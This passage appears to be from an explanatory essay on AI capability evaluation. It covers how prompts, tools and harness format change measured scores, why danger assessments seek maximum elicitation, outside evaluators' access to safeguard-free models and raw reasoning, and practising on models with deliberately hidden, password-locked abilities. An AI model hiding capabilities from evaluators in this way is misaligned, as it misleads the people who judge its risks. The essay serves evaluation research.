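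In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model without expensive retraining, including better prompts, tools and surrounding software. They estimated that most of these helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. An evaluation can therefore go out of date when someone finds a new improvement, even if the model's weights stay the same.

Evaluators can't list in advance everything that is worth changing. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game in several forms. When the model received the grid as numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write and run code, it needed six, fewer than the human baseline of about ten. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers mean little. A grid of numbers also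 doesn't stop every model, since OpenAI's harness also presents the games as text. But an evaluator who had tried only the numeric grid would have recorded a failure.

Whether to look for the best conditions depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing between two models may want identical conditions, but someone who needs to know whether a model is dangerous wants the highest score it can honestly reach, because a user with bad intentions won't keep to the evaluator's harness. Outside evaluators are given access partly to remove known causes of misleadingly low scores. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that what OpenAI supplied for its evaluation of Sol included the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming product. METR worked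 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report.

Developers make similar allowances in their own tests. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and it tested Astra without the safeguards that customers face when measuring its ability to attack software. Without them, Astra scored 100 per cent on one test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks. The version on sale refuses advanced requests of this kind, so in Harding and Sharadin's terms, its safeguards mask the ability.

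These practices remove obstacles that evaluators already know about, but they don't show whether an evaluator has tried hard enough. One way for evaluators to check is to practise on models with a deliberately hidden ability. If a team can recover that ability with a week's work, then a week of failure on an ordinary model is some evidence that the model lacks the ability the team was looking for. But a team that practised on models whose hidden ability is unlocked by a password could still miss an ability that appears only when the model has a better memory.
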